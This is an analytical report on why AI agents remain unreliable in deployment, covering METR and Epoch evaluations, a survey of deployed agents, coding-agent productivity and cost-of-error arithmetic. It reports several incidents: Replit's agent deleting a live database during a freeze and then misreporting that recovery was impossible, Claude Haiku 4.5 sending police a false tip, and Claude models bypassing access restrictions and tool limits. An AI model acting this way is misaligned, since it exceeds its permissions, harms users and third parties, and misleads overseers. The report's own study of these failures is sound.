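METR tested models' judgment in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues also extended the time-horizon measurements. The judgment tasks are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful.

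The same tests still show progress. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet METR's standard without being one its researchers would want to use. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many human-designed evaluations METR's staff would call useful, since many human proposals presumably fail too.

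In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models only had to recognize good arguments, not write them, so the task tested judgment separately from writing. But philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so the result depends on whose scores METR treated as correct.

Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Kapoor, who helped run the Princeton reliability tests, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

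### Results from inside AI companies

OpenAI reported a similar gap two days before METR's update. It wrote that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing OpenAI's and Google's internal 80% time horizons with estimates of the same models' horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

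These ratios probably overstate how much agents lose on real work. Naam extrapolated his METR figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and even the 80% horizons that METR measured are uncertain. The companies may also base their task lengths on employees who already know the project, whereas METR uses newcomers. The same job would then count as shorter, and an agent's horizon would shrink even if its performance stayed the same. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, however. Messier tasks and stricter standards for success probably explain some of the rest.

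### Other explanations for the failures

**Missing context.** Epoch gave models about as much information as a new employee gets, but judged them by the standard for its employees. A new employee might also fail at first, and could ask a colleague what a good report looks like. But missing context doesn't explain some of the failures well. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still made a graphic cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. Astra also didn't need to know anything about Epoch to investigate why 22% of its runs were empty.

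**Prompts and scaffolds.** A better scaffold might have raised the scores, as OpenAI's two settings did for ARC-AGI-3. For instance, developers could tell the model to write several drafts or have a second copy review the first one's work. But that review helps only if the copy can recognize better work, and Hong found that models preferred their own output. Because of this bias, developers who used a model's judgments as training rewards for work that no program can grade might teach it to produce more of what it already favors.

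Epoch's graders may have been too strict or subjective. Epoch set its own standard and graded the work itself, so another organization might have accepted some of what it rejected. People may also judge AI work more harshly when it threatens to replace their own. Taste matters more in grading graphics than in grading research, where some errors were clear mistakes. Low scores on GDPx, whose tasks Kan and colleagues built with 14 outside partners, suggest that Epoch's staff are not unusually harsh. But GDPx's tasks are very difficult by design, so its scores show little about ordinary office work.

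The tasks that no program can grade may also be harder. Models fall short even on some tasks with a clear result. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the easiest setting of the strategy game Slay the Spire but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of grading, researchers would need two sets of tasks that are equally hard for people, only one of which a program can grade.

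Epoch found that the leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. One would expect this gap if training on checkable tasks generalized only partly to other work. But open-weight models (those that anyone can download) struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks, so a general lack of ability is at least as good an explanation for their results.

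### Would another attempt help?

The October round gave each model only one attempt per task, so it can't directly show whether a model would repeat its mistakes. The results still limit how much of the failure could be due to inconsistency. If a leading model had an independent 50% chance of meeting the standard on each of the 11 tasks, its chance of failing all of them would be 1 in 2,048. Even with a 24% chance on each task, it would fail all 11 only about 5% of the time. Including the chart task that Epoch removed would make the models look somewhat better, but it is unlikely that they can usually do the remaining tasks and failed only through bad luck.

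The kinds of mistake also suggest a shared weakness in ability or training rather than random slips, which would probably vary more. Models from different companies reused old ideas, and in InnovationEval both Fable 5 and Sol inflated their results in the same way. However, only repeated runs of the same tasks could show how often each model makes each mistake.

Extra attempts are also less useful here than in programming, where automatic tests can pick out a version that works. If an agent writes a research report five times, someone at Epoch has to read all five, and may find that none is good enough to publish.

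## What organizations that deploy agents report, and what failures have cost them

Epoch's staff would not have handed any of their test tasks to a model, but many companies already use agents, mostly for narrower jobs and with people checking the results. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, an unusually careful study of such agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) concluded that reliability is the biggest challenge for their developers, although only 29 people answered the question behind that conclusion.

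### Who took part

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 of them in full production and six in final pilots. One agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval, another helps engineers diagnose outages, and a third moves code to a newer version of the data-processing software Spark. Most of the teams worked at established companies. The researchers found the first teams through their professional contacts.

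The researchers also ran an online survey, which they promoted at events for agent builders, in a university course and on social media. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described agents in production or pilots. Every question was optional, so individual results are based on fewer answers. Sixty people answered the question about how long agents run on their own, and 31 answered the one about checking results. With 30 answers, chance could easily move a percentage by 18 points in either direction.

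Citations of the study can obscure these small sample sizes. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) describes the study as a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, then lists three percentages that come from 60 survey answers, 20 interviews and 31 survey answers.

Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how developers work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The results are also becoming dated, because the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026. The researchers are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which should show what agents do and how that compares with what their developers report.

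### How companies limit their agents

In the survey, 68% of agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the interviewed teams fixed the order of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the team's systems with strict automatic checks.

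Short runs leave less room for errors to build up, but the teams gave several reasons for limiting run length. They cited agents' unpredictable planning, which is a reliability issue, as well as the complexity of the problem and the time long runs take.

Companies also restrict what agents can do. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Three ran them in sandboxes or simulations, and one built a layer of software between the agent and the company's live tools. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. About half of the agents in the survey served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they often started there because mistakes there were less serious and someone was around to catch them.

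These choices are better evidence for the bottleneck claim than any ranking of difficulties, because the companies gave up some of the benefit of using agents. An agent that can only suggest a repair, for example, saves less work than one that makes it. Still, Pan and colleagues describe read-only access as a way to manage both unreliability and security risks, so a company worried about attackers might keep it even for an agent that never made a mistake.

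Some teams also had trouble switching to a newer model, because they had adjusted their instructions, tests and scaffolds to the quirks of the old one, and these could stop working with the new one. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. The problem resembles the poor transfer between scaffolds in the training experiments, and because of it, a company may not benefit right away when a developer releases a more capable model.

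### What developers ranked first

The survey asked developers to rank five broad categories of difficulty. Pan and colleagues report that 38% of the 29 respondents (11 people) ranked "core technical performance" first, 17% (five) compliance and trust, and 3% (one) governance. The remaining 12 must have ranked one of the other two categories first.

| Category | What it includes | Ranked first by |
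|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance | Reliability and robustness, growth in users and data, speed, computing resources | 11 |
| Data and model integrity | Data quality, changes in data or tasks over time, version tracking | 12, together with the next row |
| System integration and validation | Connecting to old systems, testing, security against attack | 12, together with the previous row |
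| Compliance and user trust | Privacy, regulation, users' confidence | 5 |
| Transparency and governance | Explanations, bias, responsibility for decisions | 1 |

Pan and colleagues call reliability the primary bottleneck based on this ranking. But the technical performance category covered slow agents and a lack of computing power as well as random mistakes. Slightly more developers ranked either data or integration first than ranked technical performance first. If the researchers had combined those two categories and separated speed from technical performance, they might have reported that integration was the main problem.

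The categories also hide some reliability problems. A developer who couldn't test an agent's behavior before launch would have chosen the third row, and one whose agent got worse when the work changed would probably have chosen the second. Getting worse when the work changes is close to what this debate calls poor generalization. So the survey gives little idea of how much either weakness matters on its own.

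The interviews are more informative. Pan and colleagues found three recurring reliability problems in them, of which only the first is clearly about the agent itself. At least five teams found that mistakes increased with the complexity of the task, especially when it combined different kinds of data. At least seven lacked adequate tests and relied on experts to review the output while they built better ones. At least five had to limit what their agents did, or where they used them, because of old software and its security and compliance rules.

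### Why a survey of deployed agents can mislead

All respondents in the main results had an agent in use or in a pilot, so the results leave out companies that gave up, which can badly distort the ranking of obstacles. Suppose 100 companies try agents. Forty give up because their data is poor, 10 give up because the agent makes too many mistakes, and 50 go ahead. If all 50 name mistakes as their biggest remaining problem, a survey of deployed agents will rank reliability first, even though poor data stopped four times as many companies as mistakes did.

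The survey could also understate the effect of unreliability, because companies with no tolerance for errors may never have tried agents or may have dropped them early.

Most of the survey respondents who gave their role were technical staff, who work mainly on technical problems. A compliance officer at the same company might have ranked the categories differently. Pan and colleagues note that a low rank means developers considered a problem less pressing than the others, not that anyone had solved it.

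Even a perfect sample would show only what people believe is holding them back. A more direct test would follow companies that switch to a more dependable agent without changing their data, rules or software. If they then let the agent run for 50 steps instead of 10, or gave it permission to make changes, reliability was probably the obstacle. If they kept the old limits, the obstacle was something else.

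### How companies check the results

Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, 74% said humans check their agent's work. About half used a second model to judge it, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback and comparisons between versions.

The exceptions tended to be in programming, where teams can check code by compiling it and running its tests. The team behind the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. In regulated fields, building a test set could also take months, because experts had to write and label the cases.

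At least two teams have a second model rate its confidence in each response. They send the low-rated responses to experts and check a random sample of the rest. How well this works depends on whether the ratings separate good responses from bad ones. In the Princeton tests, agents' ratings of their own work often failed to do this. The random sample lets a team estimate how many errors the second model misses.

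Human review also has limits. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on enterprise agents, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People may trust the AI too much, or lack the knowledge to check it. The paper recommends measuring how often reviewers succeed instead of assuming they do.

Suppose an agent gets 5% of its cases wrong, and the company pays people to review every case. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 2% of all cases are still wrong. If they also wrongly overrule 1% of the correct results, the final error rate is almost 3%, so review has reduced the error rate by less than half.

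It is hard to say how often this happens with agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what people do in their real jobs. The 74% figure shows that companies don't trust their agents to work unchecked, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checkers miss.

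### How many organizations use agents

AI is now common in business, but surveys covering 2025 found that far fewer organizations used agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. It describes their use of agents as still early.

The consulting firm McKinsey found that no more than 10% of organizations were scaling agents in any one business function, according to a marketing agency's guide (Digital Applied, 2026). The share scaling agents in at least one function could be a good deal higher, because some organizations may be doing so in customer service and others in software or finance.

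The same guide cites a 2025 Cisco survey in which 83% of organizations planned to deploy autonomous agents but only about a third said their infrastructure was ready. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it benefits if companies decide they need better infrastructure. A plan to deploy agents is also easy to announce, so the 83% is better evidence of enthusiasm than of use.

Trade surveys are even harder to interpret when they report sudden changes. Plumb, for example, reported a 19-point drop in one month in the share of organizations that let agents change live systems without review or plan to do so. If the samples were random, about 50 respondents in each month would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but trade surveys rarely use random samples. The question also combines what companies do with what they intend to do, so some may have dropped a plan without removing permissions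 from any agent in use.

### What users worry about

In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to AI Native Landscape's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, unreliability was the most common concern, named by 26.7%. Participants mentioned 2.3 concerns on average. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* gives 22% for lost jobs and lost autonomy, and about 16% for weaker critical thinking.

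Everyone in the study had a Claude account, so the result doesn't show that unreliability keeps people from using AI. Most seem to have found the benefits worth the errors, since 81% said AI was advancing the life they want. They were also individuals talking about AI in general, and many may never have used an agent.

The ranking of concerns depends on who is asked and what the question is. In a separate survey, Anthropic asked Americans which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Daily users of a tool probably think first of its mistakes, while the general public may think first of its effect on their jobs.

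### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The often-repeated claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a research initiative that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report describes its findings as preliminary, and the 95% is the share of organizations that had seen no measurable return from generative AI.

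In the same report, about 60% of organizations had evaluated a custom or purchased AI system built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. By these figures, three quarters of the organizations that ran a pilot did not go on to production. That is still a high rate of failure, but the 95% that did not reach production includes many organizations that never ran a pilot. Far more organizations, nearly 40%, reported that they had deployed general-purpose chatbots.

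The statistic is also weak evidence about agents, because the report covers generative AI as a whole in the first half of 2025 and relies largely on what business leaders said. A project can miss a financial target because the tool was bad, because employees ignored it, or because nobody measured the savings.

Challapally and colleagues mainly blame the tools' failure to remember feedback and adapt to how a company works, more than infrastructure or regulation. This is closest to Karpathy's complaint that agents cannot learn on the job. Making agents more consistent at the same task would not give them that ability.

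### Data, security, cost and goals

The best-supported rival explanation is that old systems and poor data hold deployments back. These problems received many of the first-place votes in Pan and colleagues' survey and also came up in the interviews. The explanation also fits what Lorica found in other deployments.

It is harder to judge how much of an obstacle security is. About 69% of the surveyed agents handled confidential data, yet the interviewed teams said they put the quality of the agents' work ahead of security. They could do so because many had already restricted their agents to reading data or to serving employees. Security might become a bigger obstacle if companies removed those restrictions.

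Cost seems to have mattered less, at least to companies that deployed agents. The interviewed teams called the expense of running a model negligible compared with the pay of the medical professionals or senior engineers whose time it saves. High-volume work was an exception, and one team trained an open model to run on graphics cards its company already owned. Few teams needed fast responses either, and four of 27 survey respondents called slow responses a critical problem. Companies that found agents too expensive or slow presumably never deployed them, so the sample would not include them.

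Unclear goals could explain some of the cancellations that Gartner expects. Among deployed agents, 80% were meant to raise productivity, which is fairly easy to measure by timing the work. Only 12% were meant to reduce risk, where benefits may take a long time to appear. Even so, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with another way of doing the job. Without such a comparison, a manager may find it hard to defend the agent's budget, even if the agent works well.

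### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit on a project under a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Lemkin's posts, the agent despite the freeze deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data.

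The lasting damage was therefore small, though it could have been much worse if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up on the data. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Bad permissions are the clearest cause. Replit let an agent that was still developing the software access the live database, which Masad said "should never be possible". With a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only a test copy. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

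Permissions don't explain why the agent ignored the freeze. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. A language model generates such an explanation the same way as any other text, so the agent's answer is poor evidence of what went wrong. The empty results may have been an unfamiliar situation that the agent handled badly. It may also have lost track of the instruction, as agents often do in long runs. Fortune's account contains no sign that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

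A single run also cannot show whether an agent is inconsistent. Replit would have to recreate the situation many times to learn whether the agent deletes the database every time or once in a thousand runs. The difference hardly mattered to Lemkin, given how severe the single failure was.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second incident happened during a test but affected a real website. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description". The website gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

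The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police found the tip in their records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The incident seems to have done little harm beyond taking up the time of those who looked into it, though a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after a false lead.

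Anthropic's instructions were partly to blame. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model had been asked to make up tasks, and on most websites a made-up form entry would do little harm. But an employee with the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness statement in a murder case. The webpage made the stakes clear, so unfamiliar conditions are at most a partial explanation.

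Whether this counts as misaligned behavior depends on the definition. The model did roughly what it had been told, and there is no reported evidence that it meant to mislead the police. But it gave them false information that nobody had asked for, and a well-behaved agent would have stopped at that form even if its instructions didn't cover it. As with Replit, one run isn't enough to tell how consistently the model would do this.

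Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, all of which the company says had minimal real-world impact. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for opening webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

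An agent that always finds a way past a restriction is consistent, so its problem is different from erratic performance. It may even score higher on tests that reward only finished tasks. Better pass^k scores would not fix this problem, and an agent that tries harder could make it worse. The small models that Lv and colleagues trained had a similar problem with impossible tasks.

Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches these actions. Replit likewise restricted what its agent could access. Both companies gave their agents less freedom after a failure, much as the teams in Pan and colleagues' study had done in advance.

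## Why coding agents spread despite their errors

Most of the companies in Pan and colleagues' study limit their agents to short runs, but some software companies now let agents write nearly all of their code, even though coding agents still make many mistakes. This suggests that unreliability alone isn't enough to keep agents out of a line of work.

### How much code agents write

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, although people still direct the development of new models.

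Neither figure measures how useful the code is. When code takes little effort to write, engineers also produce code that would not have been worth a person's time. An agent can also write code without running the project. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in over 90% of Anthropic's research and development but leads only 26% of the tasks. Anthropic sells coding agents, so high figures also help its marketing.

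Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three leading models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, their changes added up to more than 24 hours of work. METR (2026) noted in February that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of all commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

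Use is growing even though many developers do not trust the output. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of respondents did not trust it. Dubach reports that 66% named code that is "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration.

### How programmers catch and undo mistakes

Programmers have several easy ways to find an agent's mistakes. The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, often catches certain errors within seconds. Tests run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent usually works on a separate copy of the code, and its changes affect other people only after someone merges them. If a mistake still gets through, the team can go back to any earlier version saved in version control.

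Many other jobs lack these safeguards. Tian points out in *A Data-Driven Explanation* that tests show a developer which of several attempts worked, whereas a company can't process a refund four times and keep the best one. Even in programming, version control usually doesn't cover customer data, so an agent like Replit's, with access to a live database, can do damage that is harder to undo.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes the checks that Anthropic's Claude Code team runs on every change. Claude first runs the tests, and a second copy of Claude reads the change without having seen the work behind it. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, while others vote on whether each reported bug is real. After a separate security review and another round of automatic tests, a classifier rates the change's risk and sets how many people must review it, which can be none.

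Developers can also use tests to score an agent's attempts during training. Agents may therefore have spread in programming partly because they fail less often there than in other fields, as well as because their failures do little harm.

Coding agents still fail often. METR's *Notes* summarizes a March 2026 study of changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback, which developers can give by treating the first attempt as a draft.

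### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone chose to test. If an agent writes the proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify it.

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an erratic agent's accepted proofs are as trustworthy as any other agent's, even if it needs fifty attempts to find one. The extra attempts only make the agent more expensive to run. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k (whether any of k attempts succeeds) rather than pass^k (whether all of them do).

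However, a proof covers only the property it states. A proof that a program can't crash from a memory error doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. A person still has to decide which properties are worth proving, and the proof checker can't check whether that choice was good.

### What an error costs

Suppose a task costs $200 when a person does it. An agent's run costs $5, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a person can review the result for $40. If the review catches every failure and a person then does the task, the expected cost is

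5 + 40 + 0.2 × 200 = $85.

The agent is wrong one time in five but still cuts the cost by more than half. With equally good review, it would save money at any success rate above 22.5%.

Now suppose that nobody reviews the work and that each failure costs $2,000. The expected cost is

5 + 0.2 × 2,000 = $405,

about twice what a person costs. The unattended agent becomes cheaper than a person only if it fails less than 9.75% of the time, so it needs a success rate above about 90%. If a failure costs $200,000, it needs about 99.9%, or three of Karpathy's nines.

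A company that already reviews its agent's work should require an even higher success rate before it stops reviewing. Stopping saves $40 per task, but each failure then costs $2,000 instead of the $200 it costs to have a person do the task. Stopping therefore saves money only if the agent fails less than 40/1,800 of the time, which means it must succeed on more than about 97.8% of tasks. If each failure cost $200,000, it would have to succeed on about 99.98%.

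These thresholds apply only if people never make mistakes. If a person doing the task also fails 1% of the time, with the same consequences, the agent needs to succeed only about 98.9% of the time, instead of 99.9%, to beat the person when each failure costs $200,000. The case for demanding very high reliability from agents is strongest in tasks where people already achieve it.

Failures cost less when the company can undo them. Suppose it notices a bad change within minutes and spends $300 to undo it and have a person redo the work. Skipping the review then costs 5 + 0.2 × 300 = $65 per task, less than the $85 with review, so an agent that fails one time in five can work unattended.

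Princeton's *Key Findings* calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures "unacceptable" for unattended work. The calculation supports a higher standard for unattended agents than for those that assist people, but not a fixed threshold, because a 90% success rate is more than enough when each failure costs $300 and would be ruinous at $200,000.

Automatic tests can reverse the usual preference for consistent agents. Suppose perfect tests cost nothing to run, nobody reviews the work, and the agent gets up to three attempts before a person takes over. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt costs about $8 per task. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks costs $47, because retrying never solves the other 20%.

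The table shows the expected cost when the agent succeeds 80% of the time and a $40 review catches only some of the failures, as real reviews do.

| Share of failures caught | Each missed failure costs $2,000 | Each missed failure costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $85 | $85 |
| 99% | $89 | $485 |
| 90% | $121 | $4,081 |
| 60% | $229 | $16,069 |
| No review | $405 | $40,005 |

If each failure costs $2,000, an agent whose work is reviewed is cheaper than a person as long as the reviewers catch at least about 68% of failures. If each failure costs $200,000, they have to catch 99.7%, and few companies know whether their reviewers are that good. The same agent with the same careless review can therefore be tolerable for an internal tool but disastrous for a payment system.

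### METR's studies of developer productivity

Widespread use doesn't prove that coding agents are worth the trouble, because developers can misjudge how much the agents help. In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI had made them faster. The result is still a good reason to be cautious about self-reports, but the tools in that trial were far weaker than today's.

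METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. If the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, the experiment underestimates its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Some participants worked on something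 else while their agents ran, which made it hard to report how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Even the 12% speedup is far below the tenfold saving that the developer with the 20-hour tasks described, but such extreme tasks are the least likely to be in the data.

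METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. Later evidence supports this, though it is less rigorous than a randomized trial. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, they reported working about three times as fast with AI but raising the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. The increase in useful work was therefore probably much smaller than the increase in code.

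METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

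### Has review become the new limit?

If a person must still spend $40 worth of time reviewing each task, review soon limits how much an agent can help. In the example, a developer using an agent that succeeds 80% of the time spends $80 worth of time per task on reviewing and redoing failed work. The developer can therefore complete 2.5 times as many tasks as before. Raising the success rate to 99% increases this to 4.8 times, but even a perfect agent would increase it only to five times. Beyond 99%, the company gains mostly by reviewing less.

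Anthropic can't be reviewing code the way it did in 2024. If its engineers spent a tenth of their working hours reading each other's code that year, reading 45 times as much code with the same care would take four and a half times their total working hours.

The Claude Code team treats human attention as the scarce resource. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team looks for the least human review that doesn't lead to more incidents or more reverted (later undone) changes. paddo reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

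This is a good result, but if the number of changes doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes. The revert count also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code in mind, which could make subtle mistakes harder to spot. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

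The automated reviewers are all versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots. Two reviewers that each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but still only 60% if they missed the same ones. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. These are one developer's records, and paddo may have asked for second opinions mainly on risky changes, but 29 of 51 is high enough that other teams should try the same check.

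Automated checks have limits too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs increased 25-fold in six months. The company patched the test-selection service three times before finding a lasting fix.

Review may not be the only new limit. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, Adam Wolff of the Claude Code team argues that the hard part is now deciding how to design the software, and that a team must be able to quickly withdraw features that turn out badly. Review also has not stopped Anthropic from taking on large projects. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) describes how the company used coding agents to redesign its version control system in five months. Newman considers it a four-year project. Review seems to be a hard limit mainly for teams that require a person to read every line. Other teams can avoid this limit, but they take on a risk that nobody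 has measured well.

### Where checking costs as much as the work

Programmers can review code for much less than it costs to write. In the example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves money only if a thorough review costs less than $155. If the review costs as much as the work, even a perfect agent costs $205 per task, including the review, compared with $200 for a person. Reviewing a research report can cost nearly as much as producing it, because a reader may have to repeat much of the analysis to know whether its conclusion is right.

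Quick partial checks are risky in such fields. Tian cites a study of customer-service runs that had passed an automatic check of the final result. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of these runs contained at least one violation, such as a misquoted fee or an invented policy. A person could find these mistakes by reading the whole conversation, but that takes much longer than checking the database.

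A company in this position has to trust the agent or do without it, so reliability matters far more than it does in programming. If each failure costs $2,000, an unattended agent that succeeds 95% of the time costs an average of $105 per task. That is cheaper than a person, but the company has to verify the 95% success rate by carefully checking at least a sample of the work.

Good confidence ratings would help too. Suppose the 20% of tasks with the lowest confidence contain 80% of the failures, and the company gives those tasks to a person. The average cost then falls from $105 to $65. If the ratings are no better than chance, the same policy raises the average cost to $125.

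The company can also change the work so that mistakes are easier to undo. For instance, a shop that waits a day before paying each refund can cancel the ones it finds to be wrong.
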